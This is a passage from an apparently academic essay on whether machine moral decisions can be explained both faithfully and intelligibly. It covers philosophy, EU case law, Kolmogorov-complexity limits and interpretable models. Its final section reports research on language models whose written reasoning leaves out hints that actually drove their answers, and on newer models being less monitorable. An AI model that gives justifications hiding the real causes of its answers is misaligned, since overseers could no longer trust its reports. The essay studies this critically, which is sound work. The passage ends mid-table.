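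The robot might instead say that it told Daniel because she was in danger. This is clear, and it may be a good justification. But suppose that the patients in the records mostly asked for secrecy when they were hiding something dangerous. The network might then have learned to pass on whatever a patient asks it to keep quiet, and to give the danger almost no weight. If so, the robot told Daniel because Ruth asked it not to, though her request should have counted against telling him. A month later, Ruth asks the robot not to tell Daniel about the surprise party she is planning for his fiftieth birthday, and it tells him. When she falls again and forgets to ask for secrecy, it says nothing.

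The false explanation does more harm than the unreadable one. Ruth knows that a list of weights has taught her nothing, but she relies on the clear but false answer when she decides what to tell the robot next. Alaieri and Vellino hope that understandable explanations will give people grounds for trusting robots, and might eventually convince them that robots make better ethical decisions than humans. However, an explanation like the one Ruth received could be just as convincing if it were false.

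### What a listener should be able to do

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, treats moral understanding as a set of abilities. To understand why a moral claim is true, a person has to believe the claim, believe the right reason for it, and be able to use the reason in six ways. Take the claim that it was right to tell Daniel, and suppose the reason is that Ruth was in serious danger and he could protect her. (Hills's definition applies only to true claims, so assume that this one is true.) A person who understands it can:

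- follow someone else's explanation of why it was right
- explain why in their own words
- conclude that it was right when they hear about the danger and what Daniel could do
- draw the right conclusion in a similar case, such as when Ruth keeps leaving the gas on
- give the right reason when they hear only that telling Daniel was right
- give the right reason in the similar case

Premise 3 concerns only the first of these abilities. But to be intelligible, an explanation must be one that people can apply to similar cases, so it has to help with the other abilities as well.

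A list of weights can seem to do this if it is short enough. Imagine a robot that rates the danger and the harm of telling from 0 to 10 and uses this formula:

score = (2 × danger) − (6 if Ruth asks for secrecy) − (harm that telling would do her)

If the danger is 7 and the harm of telling is 5, the score is 14 − 6 − 5 = 3, and the robot tells Daniel because the score is above zero. Daniel can follow the sum and explain it to his sister. Given the ratings, he can also work out whether the robot would tell him about the gas. But he has learned only what the robot will do, while Hills's abilities concern why it is right to tell him. The formula doesn't explain why Ruth's request should count for 6 and not 16. A robot that betrays secrets because they are secrets might add 6 for the request instead of subtracting it, and Daniel would find that formula just as easy to use.

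A rule works better if it includes a reason, such as "tell a relative about any serious danger that the relative can prevent". Daniel can apply this to the falls and to the gas. He may still not know what to do when Ruth starts giving most of her pension to a new friend, because he can't tell from the rule whether that is a serious danger. Hills discusses the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, a man who sincerely opposes sexism but recognises only blatant cases. When women explain why a subtler case is sexist, he can sometimes see it, but he is bad at judging whether the next case is sexist too. Shorter explanations wouldn't help Peter, since he could follow some of the ones he heard. He might learn more from a program like GenEth, because he could compare its training cases with the new one.

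Even a good explanation rarely produces all six abilities by itself. Hills compares moral understanding to knowing how to do something. People seldom learn to swim just by listening to instructions, and they usually need practice to acquire moral understanding too. So it would be unfair to reject a machine's explanation just because the listener doesn't understand the matter at once. A fairer test is whether people get better at judging new cases as they hear such explanations, ask questions about them and try applying them.

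This weakens premise 3. People can follow only a short explanation at a time, but a trainee nurse hears thousands over several years and ends up with an understanding that nobody could have given her in an afternoon. A machine could teach people in the same way, through one true local explanation after another, but only if its decisions followed a pattern that humans can learn.

In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa objects that Hills's conception is too narrow, partly because it can't account for the importance of first-hand experience. On Sliwa's view, moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. Daniel might give excellent reasons for telling Ruth's secret, yet not grasp what losing her home would mean to her until he had spent months in hospital himself. If so, he lacks something that no explanation could give him.

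### How much a machine should have to reveal

How much explanation people need may also depend on what the machine does. In *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023) propose four levels of interpretability and recommend a minimum for each type of machine. The lowest level is a black box, an opaque system with no explanation. The second adds a separate program that explains the black box's decisions afterwards. The third, algorithmic transparency, requires a formal understanding of how the system learns. The highest, decomposability, requires an intuitive, step-by-step explanation of every major moral decision.

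| Type of machine | Recommended minimum |
|---|---|
| Black box with a narrow, well-defined task | Explanations or sequences of decisions that are consistent across important groups of people |
| Single-purpose machine | Formal guarantees about its behaviour |
| General-purpose machine | The same guarantees, and step-by-step explanations suited to the task |
| Large-scale system that serves several kinds of people | Strong guarantees, and explanations suited to each kind of person, both formal and in words |

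Their reason is that a machine that can do more can also do more harm. Someone who writes a program for their own use that puts cheerful news stories first doesn't need to make it transparent. If millions of people use the same program, it may help create echo chambers. A robot that dealt only with Ruth's falls might need just a guarantee that it would never tell Daniel about a risk below 20%. If it also managed her money, her visitors and her medicine, it would have to explain its steps.

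Asking more of more powerful machines makes sense, but according to premise 2 they will also be the hardest to explain. Vijayaraghavan and Badea acknowledge that every explanation simplifies the system it describes (how much accuracy this must lose is a mathematical question), and that they are proposing general rules on limited evidence. They hope that language models' written reasoning will help ordinary users, but the steps users read may not be the ones that led to the decision.

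Their scale also measures how much of the machine's workings people can see, which may differ from how much they understand. The guarantee would assure Ruth that the robot won't gossip about small risks, but it wouldn't help her understand why it was right to tell Daniel about a large one. Vijayaraghavan and Badea mainly want interpretability for finding and preventing errors, and a guarantee may be enough for that.

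### Explanations that help people object

Ruth may want an explanation so that she can challenge what the robot did. Aijaz, in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, sets out five grounds on which people may contest a machine's moral decision. In Ruth's case they might look like this:

- Ethical: the robot broke a confidence that it had a duty to keep.
- Epistemological: it relied on false information, because it had counted a dropped saucepan as a fall.
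- Explainable: nobody can tell her what led to the decision.
- Empirical: the decision had an unintended result, since Ruth now hides her falls from the robot as well.
- Evaluative: neither Ruth nor anyone else had a way to stop the message or overrule the robot.

Ruth wouldn't need to know anything about how the robot works to complain that she had no way to stop the message. She would need a faithful explanation to complain about the saucepan, because she can't dispute a fall if she doesn't know the robot counted it. Her complaint that the robot broke a confidence depends on moral argument, although it would help her to know what the robot had taken into account.

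Aijaz supports the explainable ground by arguing that artificial moral agents are black boxes that even experts can hardly decipher. This isn't true of programs such as MedEthEx, which state the principle they use. If it is true of every neural network, people could contest any network's moral decision on this ground, whether good or bad. Aijaz also acknowledges that people usually contest a machine only after it is in use, that a problem affecting one person is harder to contest than one affecting a community, and that it is often unclear how existing AI guidelines apply.

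European law gives people one way to demand an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case about credit scoring. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. When CK asked for an explanation, the firm gave her a score and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. According to the Viennese court that referred the case, this information suggested that her credit standing was very good. The explanation was fairly clear, but it didn't match the assessment used to refuse her the contract.

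An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought the firm should disclose its formula and the value it had given CK for each factor. The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled instead that people can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. The explanation must therefore be both faithful and possible for people to follow. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A firm can't refuse to explain because its system is complicated, and Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had reached the result it actually used.

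The Court accepted something like premise 3 but still required a true and intelligible explanation. It could do this because, unlike premise 4, it did not require the explanation to cover everything the system does. It suggested that in a case like CK's it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a local explanation, and someone with access to the system can check it by rerunning the system with different data. The manufacturer of Ruth's robot could give the network her message about the falls without the request for secrecy, and find that the robot keeps quiet. The explanation would then be that the robot wouldn't have told Daniel if she hadn't asked it not to. This explanation is short and true, and it exposes the fault without anyone having to interpret the network's weights.

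Langenbucher and Bauer (2025), in *Explaining credit scores*, ask whether the ruling improves transparency, and there are reasons to doubt it. Many changes might have altered the result, and a manufacturer could choose one that doesn't harm it, for example that the robot would have kept a 60-year-old's secret. Ruth would also need several comparisons to guess what the robot would do with her next secret. And because the explanation is causal, CK might learn that a different address would have got her the contract, but not why an address should matter. She would need a justifying explanation to judge whether that was fair, and the ruling doesn't require one.

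If a firm objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. CK could then receive an account she can follow, while someone with the full details checks that it is true. The right applies to decisions that a system makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects. It isn't obvious that telling a woman's son about her falls would count. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, notes that the case could also help determine the scope of a separate right in the European Union's AI Act, which covers decisions made with high-risk AI systems.

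### Whether a machine's reasons carry authority

An explanation could be true, clear and useful to someone who wants to object, and still lack force because it comes from a machine. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues that the force of a moral claim depends partly on who makes it. He imagines a man named Adam whose father is in a coma. With further treatment the father would probably live for another ten years in poorer health, and without it his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps well. Sparrow contrasts him with a man who uses an app to calculate the cost of a mortgage, which is sensible because anyone could do the calculation for him. Adam, however, has hardly thought about a decision that only he can make and may come to regret.

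Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow says that people with moral authority "stand behind" their words. We listen to them because of how they have lived and how seriously they speak. A sentence that is profound when an admirable person says it can be banal when printed on a tea towel. Machines have not lived such lives, and they lack the faces and bodies through which people show that they mean what they say. Sparrow also struggles to imagine that a machine could ever feel remorse.

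Sparrow himself grants that some moral advice is equally valuable whoever gives it, such as an explanation of how to compare the expected results of two choices, and that a machine could offer advice as a book does. Much of what Ruth needs is of this kind. If the robot says that she fell twice and that a handrail would have helped, she can check both claims and decide for herself how much they matter. Hills similarly distinguishes taking someone's moral verdict on trust from talking a problem through, which exercises a person's own understanding. Authority matters much more when Ruth has to take the robot's word for something, and she has to do that less often when the robot explains itself well.

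Sparrow might answer that somebody should still be answerable to Ruth for the broken confidence. He thinks a machine's designers or users are responsible for what it does, so one of them could vouch for the robot's reasons. To do that honestly, that person would need a faithful explanation of why the robot acted as it did. Sparrow doubts that any amount of output could establish what is going on inside a machine. He is writing about feelings such as remorse, and he may be right about those. But investigators can study what led to a decision without relying on what the machine says, by changing the facts of the case and seeing whether its decision changes.

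The reply is weaker where a reason depends on experience, which Sliwa thinks Hills's account leaves out. The robot might cite an accurate survey to tell Ruth that many people are happier in a care home than they expected to be. Ruth could still reasonably give more weight to the view of a friend who had dreaded the move as much as she does and had then lived in a home for a year.

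## Mathematical limits on short and faithful explanations

The manufacturer of Ruth's robot could rerun the system without her request for secrecy and then truthfully explain one disclosure in a sentence. Under premise 4 of the incompatibility argument, that sentence would not count as an explanation, because it covers only one decision, not the whole pattern behind the robot's decisions. Two recent mathematical works examine how long an explanation of the whole pattern has to be. They confirm part of the argument, but the implications for moral decisions depend on how complicated the pattern is and how much of it people want explained.

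### How long a pattern is

Both works use Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces something. A million repetitions of "01" have a very low complexity, because one line of code can print them. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about two million bits, because no program can do much better than list the results. Switching to another programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. Writing a short program for a pattern shows that it is simple, but showing that a pattern is complicated is much harder, because no algorithm can calculate the complexity of every pattern.

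Suppose a care robot decides whether to reveal a secret by answering ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the danger is serious, whether the patient is confused and whether a relative can help. The answers can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so a full account of the robot's conduct has to specify its decision for each one.

If the considerations add up, the account is short. Each of the ten considerations gets one of 32 possible weights, which takes 5 bits to specify. The robot tells the relative if the weights of the "yes" answers add up to at least a threshold, and specifying the threshold takes another 5 bits. The account therefore takes 55 bits, plus a short fixed instruction to add and compare. It gets longer if the weight of a consideration depends on which others are present.

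| What has a weight of its own | Numbers to specify | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Each consideration | 11 | 55 |
| Each consideration and each pair | 56 | 280 |
| Each consideration, pair and group of three | 176 | 880 |
| Nothing (a list of all the verdicts) | 1,024 | 1,024 |

If groups of four also had their own weights, listing the verdicts would take fewer bits than listing the weights. No pattern of verdicts needs a description longer than the list of all 1,024, and most possible patterns need one nearly that long. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible lists but fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁴ programs shorter than 1,014 bits, so fewer than one list in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the list.

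A pattern can be short even when every consideration depends on the others. If the robot tells the relative whenever an odd number of the answers are "yes", changing any answer reverses which way all the others count. That is a more extreme interaction than any particularists describe. The rule would be an absurd ethic, but it fits in one sentence.

A list of 1,024 verdicts fits on a page, so a nurse could at least look up a case. With 30 considerations, the adding rule takes 155 bits, but the full list takes more than a billion bits. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) estimates that a person reading day and night would get through about four billion bits a year, so the list would take about three months to read.

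### A simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the original system. Rao's central theorem is that an explanation whose Kolmogorov complexity is lower than the system's by more than a fixed constant must give a different answer from the system on at least one input. If the two matched on every input, the program for the explanation would also be a program for the system, so the system could not be more complex than the explanation.

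This supports the incompatibility argument if premise 4 means that an explanation must be right about every possible case. A machine whose pattern is too complex for people to follow would then have no explanation that was both intelligible and faithful. But the theorem guarantees only that a simpler explanation gets at least one case wrong. Suppose the robot uses the adding rule in 1,023 of 1,024 cases and makes an exception in the other. It takes ten bits to identify the exception, so the full pattern has a complexity of roughly 65 bits. The 55-bit rule is then a false account of the pattern, but it is wrong in less than 0.1% of cases. Most doctors could work with a rule that accurate, unless somebody might die in the exceptional case.

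Rao draws the stronger conclusion that no regulation can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret and negligible error. Rao argues that the error stops being negligible as systems become much more complex than people can grasp. The theorem doesn't show this, because it guarantees only one wrong answer, however large the difference in complexity. The conclusion follows only if a mistake on a single conceivable input counts as non-negligible error.

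Rao also claims that a simpler explanation must have an average error above zero over the inputs the system actually receives. This is true if every input has some chance of occurring, but not otherwise. Suppose two of the ten questions are whether the patient is unconscious and whether the patient has just asked for secrecy. Both can't be true, so 256 of the 1,024 combinations never arise. The robot might use the adding rule in the other 768 cases and have patternless verdicts, left over from its training, for the impossible ones. The whole system would then have a complexity of at least about 256 bits, yet the 55-bit rule would never be wrong in practice.

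The proof mishandles inputs that never occur. It replaces the system with a simpler one that gives the same answers to every input that does occur, and the argument is that this would make the original system simpler than it is. But recovering the original from its replacement takes extra bits to specify the verdicts on inputs that never occur, so there is no contradiction. A later theorem in the same work depends on ignoring these inputs. It shows that if a system's inputs have a thousand dimensions but lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the length of a good explanation depends on the surface's ten dimensions.

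A defender of premise 4 could reply that a general ethic has to cover cases nobody foresaw, so it is risky to ignore a case just because it has never come up. That is a fair reason to consider unprecedented cases, but not impossible ones.

Short explanations do much worse when the verdicts have no pattern. The method of Rao's proof implies that for nearly every patternless list of 1,024 verdicts, no 55-bit explanation gets more than about 65% of them right, when tossing a coin would get 50%. Rao's broader claim, that for nearly every random list any explanation even slightly shorter than the list must be wrong at least a quarter of the time, is too strong. An explanation could store 922 of the 1,024 verdicts and answer "yes" to the remaining 102, and it would be wrong in only about 5% of cases. Rao's proof works only for explanations up to about 18% of the length of the list.

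If right action were patternless, then, short explanations of it would be almost worthless. But as Jackson, Pettit and Smith pointed out, nobody could learn it from examples either. A machine couldn't learn it that way any more than a person could, so this possibility doesn't support the incompatibility argument, which requires a machine that acts rightly. Rao's theorems allow for a pattern that is regular enough to learn but too long to explain, but they give no reason to think that morality has such a pattern.

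### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Suzuki and Wang add the quality of the machine's performance to the mathematics. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold together:

- The AI works in a complex environment, where the right outputs have a high Kolmogorov complexity even for someone who knows the inputs.
- The AI performs well.
- People can interpret the explanation of the AI.
- The explanation is completely faithful.

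They assume only that an interpretable explanation has to be fairly short, since people can't understand an explanation too long to finish reading, and they leave interpretability otherwise undefined. They then prove that no completely faithful explanation is that short. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can read it and calculate, as precisely as anyone likes, the probability of every output the AI might give. With lengths in bits, their result is the following inequality.

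−log₂ Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

- x is an input, y is an output, and Q(y|x) is the probability that the AI responds to x with y. If y is the right output, −log₂ Q(y|x) measures how badly the AI does. It is 0 if the AI is certain to produce y and 10 if the chance is 1 in 1,024.
- e is a completely faithful explanation of how the AI responds to x, |e| is the number of characters in it, and L is the largest number of bits that a character takes, which is 7 for plain English text.
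- 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) is a small allowance for marking where the explanation ends.
- C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y when it receives x.
- c is a constant that doesn't depend on the AI, the input or the output.

The proof uses the explanation as part of a program. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate the probability of each output and assign shorter code words to likelier outputs. A standard method gives y a code word of at most −log₂ Q(y|x) + 4 bits. The explanation, the code word and a fixed decoding program together form a program that prints y on receiving x. By definition, no such program can be shorter than C(y|x). So if y is complex and the AI is likely to produce it, the code word is short and the explanation has to supply the rest of the program's minimum length. Averaging over inputs and outputs gives the same result for a whole environment.

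Suppose a hospital machine is almost certain to write the right discharge plan for a patient, and that the plan has a complexity of 50,000 bits given the patient's file. A completely faithful explanation must then be about 50,000 bits long, minus the constant. This is about 7,000 characters or 1,500 words, which a nurse could read in under seven minutes. For a single output, the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the output itself, because "print this text" is always one way to produce it. A copy of the plan with a note that the machine was certain to write it would count as completely faithful. But it wouldn't give a causal explanation, because the definition concerns what the machine would do and not what made it do so. Suzuki and Wang point out that the output can be defined to include the machine's internal states. The explanation would then have to cover those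 too, and might have to be very long.

Most moral verdicts are much shorter than a discharge plan. A program that prints "yes" takes a few bits, however difficult the case was, so C(y|x) is never more than a small constant. The inequality then holds for any explanation, including an empty one. Suzuki and Wang extend their result to global explanations by observing that these must be at least as long as any local one, up to a constant. This adds nothing for a machine that only answers yes or no, because the minimum length for each local explanation was already trivial.

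The inequality matters for moral verdicts only if many of them count as one output. If the robot has to produce all 1,024 verdicts at once, the output has a complexity of about 55 bits when each verdict comes from adding up the considerations, and about 1,024 bits when the verdicts follow no pattern. A completely faithful explanation must be roughly as long. The inequality can also matter for a machine that writes long advice.

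A complicated output doesn't always require a long explanation, either. Suppose a thousand wordings of some advice would be equally good, and chance picks which one counts as the right output. No machine can predict the choice, so the complexity due to chance appears as poor performance in the first term of the inequality, and the explanation need not account for it. Suzuki and Wang therefore warn against replacing complexity with entropy, which measures how unpredictable the right output is on average. An AI's average score on the first term can't be lower than the entropy, so the inequality would hold even with no explanation. Their result requires a long explanation only when the case determines the right output in a complicated way. According to premises 1 and 2, right action is determined in this way, so the theorem can't be evidence for them.

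Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that the four conditions would not conflict if someone found a short program that captured the true relation between inputs and outputs. They think this unlikely, because computers wrote poorly until language models became very large. Even a model with seven billion weights, which is small by current standards, takes up 56 billion bits at 8 bits per weight. But a model's size is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest program that captures its pattern. A model that writes fluently also has to store a huge number of facts and idioms that have nothing to do with right and wrong.

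The constant c includes the length of the program that interprets the explanation, so the limit weakens as that program gets longer. A person who hears "don't humiliate him" knows to avoid hundreds of different acts because of the shared upbringing that McDowell described, while a bare computer receives only a string of 19 characters. A program that simulated such a listener might take billions of bits, and subtracting them could leave no limit at all. The mathematics therefore restricts what a machine could explain to a reader who began with no idea of morality, but it is much less clear that it restricts what a machine could explain to Ruth.

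Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long a program takes to run, so people may be unable to use an explanation even if its complexity is low. If the complexity is high, they can't absorb all of the explanation.

### Explaining one act

For yes-or-no verdicts, then, these limits apply only to explanations that cover many decisions at once. They don't rule out a machine that has an immensely long pattern but explains each act briefly and truthfully, so the incompatibility argument needs premise 4.

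Suppose the ten-question robot has told a patient's daughter about a fall. The danger was serious, the patient was confused and the daughter could help, and the robot always tells when those three facts hold, whatever the answers to the other seven questions. Citing the three facts therefore explains the decision. Specifying which three questions matter and what their answers are takes only about ten bits, and the explanation is true in all 128 cases with those answers, an eighth of the total. A person can check it without knowing the verdicts in the other 896 cases.

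The doctor, however, also wants to know what the robot will do next time. If the next patient is in danger but not confused, the explanation doesn't apply. *Pando* (2026), a test of methods for interpreting language models, judges an explanation by whether it helps someone predict the model's answer to a new input. By that standard, a true local explanation is more valuable the more cases it covers, which depends on the pattern of the verdicts. If the 1,024 verdicts had no pattern, the robot would usually have to cite seven or eight of the ten facts to settle the verdict, and its explanation would cover only eight or four cases. Under the odd-number rule, it would have to cite all ten, since any fact it left out could reverse the verdict. Each local explanation would then cover only one case, so the doctor would learn more from the one-sentence global rule than from a hundred local explanations.

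Rao argues that local explanations are generally short. For systems whose answers change gradually, he claims that the length of a local explanation grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the size of the neighbourhood it covers. The proof establishes this only for neighbourhoods so small that a single answer is accurate enough throughout. In a larger neighbourhood, the explanation has to contain the right answer for each part, and the proof omits the bits needed to store those answers.

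A partial remedy is to state which cases an explanation covers. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends that anyone explaining a system with simpler local models report the neighbourhood each model is meant for and the share of test cases in which the fit is acceptable. It also recommends reporting where local and global explanations disagree, since a global explanation may hide differences in how the system treats groups of cases. For example, a robot might pass on most secrets on a ward for confused patients and almost none in a hospice, and a single rule fitted to both places could be wrong about each. If the explanation about the fall came with a statement of the cases it covers, the doctor would know when to stop relying on it.

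A local explanation can also mention facts without showing how the system used them. For example, a common method explains a network's label for a picture by highlighting the parts of the picture that the network relied on. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) shows a picture of a dog in which the highlighted parts are almost the same for the label "Siberian husky" as for the label "transverse flute". The highlights don't show how the network used those parts to reach either label. Similarly, the robot might truthfully say that it took a patient's request for secrecy into account, without revealing whether the request counted for or against telling.

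Rudin also objects more generally to explaining an opaque system with a second, simpler model that imitates it. "Explanations must be wrong", Rudin writes, because a perfectly faithful imitation would make the original unnecessary. An imitation that agrees with the system 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and its users can't tell which. Even an imitation that always agreed could give the wrong reasons. A system that predicts whether people released from prison will be arrested again might use age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in the data. An imitation might make the same predictions by using race, and a judge who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the system predicted a man's arrest because he is black.

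True explanations can also go out of date when an engineer retrains the system. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) observes that training can produce many networks that perform equally well but work differently inside, so even a perfectly faithful explanation describes just one of them, arbitrarily selected. It cites work in which models with nearly identical accuracy had contradictory explanations: the same feature counted for an outcome in one model and against it in another. A doctor who had spent a year learning the robot's reasons might have to start again after an update, even if the robot's test scores hadn't changed.

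### Whether accuracy costs interpretability

These problems would matter less if builders could avoid opaque systems without losing accuracy. Rudin calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The claim applies to structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and number of past offences. With such data, Rudin argues, neural networks and much simpler methods often do not differ significantly in performance.

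COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict re-arrest, uses more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest just as accurately. With that many factors, if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the methods differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Using interpretable models improved accuracy more, because people could read the models and find faults in the data.

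*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains why this happens. Many outcomes are noisy, meaning that they are partly random even given all the recorded facts. For example, police may re-arrest one of two people with the same record and not the other. When outcomes are noisy, many different models predict about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. A large collection of good models probably includes a simple one, because simple functions can usually approximate complicated ones. "Simple" here means small enough to fit on a sheet of paper. This includes additive models, in which each feature contributes to the total along its own curve. An additive model can let the risk of re-arrest fall with age and then level off, which a plain weighted sum cannot do.

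Researchers in several other fields have also found that simple models can perform about as well as complex ones. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, found that a readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites earlier work by Hand, in which simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones across a large collection of datasets. However, the remaining gap could be a serious problem for a machine that must be right every time.

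Recent comparisons are less favourable to Rudin. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an opaque model scored 0.917 and an additive one 0.900, where the score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The opaque model's advantage was small but real. A predictor built from its explanations scored 0.895, which suggests that the explanations conveyed nearly as much about the task as the additive model did. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), gradient boosting, which adds up a long series of small decision trees, beat every other family of models by a large margin on a dataset of Californian house prices. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) reports that in hybrid systems, which send some cases to a readable model and the rest to an opaque one, accuracy typically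 falls as the readable model handles more cases.

Making a model simple enough to explain may also take more computing time. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets and found that those designed to produce the sparsest models took significantly longer to train. Builders spend that extra time once, whereas an opaque model's users have to cope with its opacity for as long as they use it.

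The size of the loss depends partly on how the features interact. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models perform worse when interactions among many features dominate the data, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. For the ten-question robot, an additive model loses nothing if the considerations simply add up, and a few extra terms may be enough if only certain pairs interact. If every combination of considerations has its own verdict, no additive model can do well.

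Moral decisions fit Rudin's condition only in part. Once someone has scored a case on a few duties, as MedEthEx requires, the data form a small table with meaningful columns, and a readable rule may well perform as well as any other model. But real cases arrive as speech, text and images, and Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate vision and language. The reason given is that problems in those fields are not noisy. A picture that contains a chair always contains one, so better models can keep getting closer to perfect accuracy.

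If a general ethic settles every case, right action is like the chair, because the full facts determine the answer. Human verdicts about right action are noisy because people disagree, so a simple model might predict them about as well as a complex one, but both would make errors. If a hospital recorded only ten facts about each patient, a sheet of rules might match its best neural network, because both would lack the detail that made some cases exceptions. With the full notes, the network might start to recognise those exceptions. Rudin's argument would then no longer guarantee that a simple model could match the network, but one still might, since some problems without noise, such as addition, have very short solutions.

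## Whether language models' moral explanations match their judgments

People increasingly put moral questions to language models, which will explain any verdict on request. The explanation is usually short and clear, and it may be good moral reasoning. If it is also faithful, it is the kind of local explanation that Ruth and the doctor wanted.

### Causes that written reasoning leaves out

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. They asked each multiple-choice question twice, once on its own and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. If a model switched to that option, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1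 in 39%. In the rest, the models justified the option on other grounds.

Miles Turpin and colleagues first reported this finding, for older models, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, they showed the models solved examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then leaned towards (A) on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern.

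In both experiments, a faithful explanation would have been very short, such as "The professor chose C." According to the incompatibility argument, faithful explanations fail because the pattern behind a machine's decisions is too long for people to follow. These models left out causes that any reader could have followed, so their unfaithfulness is not evidence for the argument. It is a separate obstacle, possibly easier to remove, since none of the mathematical limits applies to such short explanations.

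Chen and colleagues used factual questions. On moral questions, a model can more easily justify its answer without mentioning the hint that led to it, because most verdicts have some respectable argument in their favour. In Kim and Flanigan's experiment, notes about expert opinion reversed over a third of the moral answers. These notes were hints of the same kind, and a model that follows one can easily cite a principle instead.

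Newer models need to write down less of their reasoning. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside neural networks, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers are less able to detect misbehaviour from it. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to measure and report monitorability, and has warned against a race into unmonitorability. In Europe, a code of practice asks developers to report it to the EU's AI Office.

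The more a model can work out without writing, the less its text has to contribute to the answer, though what it does write isn't necessarily less truthful. In a long calculation, a model may need to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text helps produce the answer. Everyday moral verdicts seldom require this, and Delphi produced them without any written reasoning. If a model can reach a verdict without the reasons it gives, those reasons need not be the real ones, so moral explanations are probably among the least dependable that language models give.

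### The same verdict on different grounds

Tests of a model's moral judgment usually compare its verdicts with human ones. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, also compared the reasons. They selected 500 short cases from ETHICS, an established collection of moral test questions, with 100 each on everyday morality, duties and excuses, justice, overall welfare, and character. Three people from a pool of five judged each case, as did seven models given the same instructions.

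The three leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the majority human verdict in 88.3% to 88.9% of cases. The four smaller open models matched it in 78.5% to 85.9%. The human judges agreed with one another 88.1% of the time, so by this test the leading models look about as reliable as another person. (The comparison flatters them a little, since it is easier to agree with a majority than with one particular person.)

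For three of the subjects, people and models also chose their reasons from a fixed list of ten principles derived from Ross's duties, including harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping, justice and respect. When they judged an everyday act wrong, they ticked one or more of these principles. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two judges by dividing the number of principles both ticked by the number at least one of them ticked. If one judge ticks harm and respect and another ticks harm and truthfulness, they share one principle out of three, an overlap of 0.33.

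For an excuse, each judge also picked one main reason for the verdict, such as that the excuse was irrelevant to the duty or morally wrong. For justice, each judge picked a single reason, such as that the person deserved the treatment. The figures for these choices are how often two judges picked the same reason. The last column of the table is the share of the divergence between people and models that remains after subtracting the divergence among people.

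| Reasons compared | Among people | Among leading models | Between people and models | Divergence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday cases | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 | 11% |
| Principles, excuses | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 | 4% |
| Main reason, excuses | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 | 21% |
| Reason, justice | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 | 22% |

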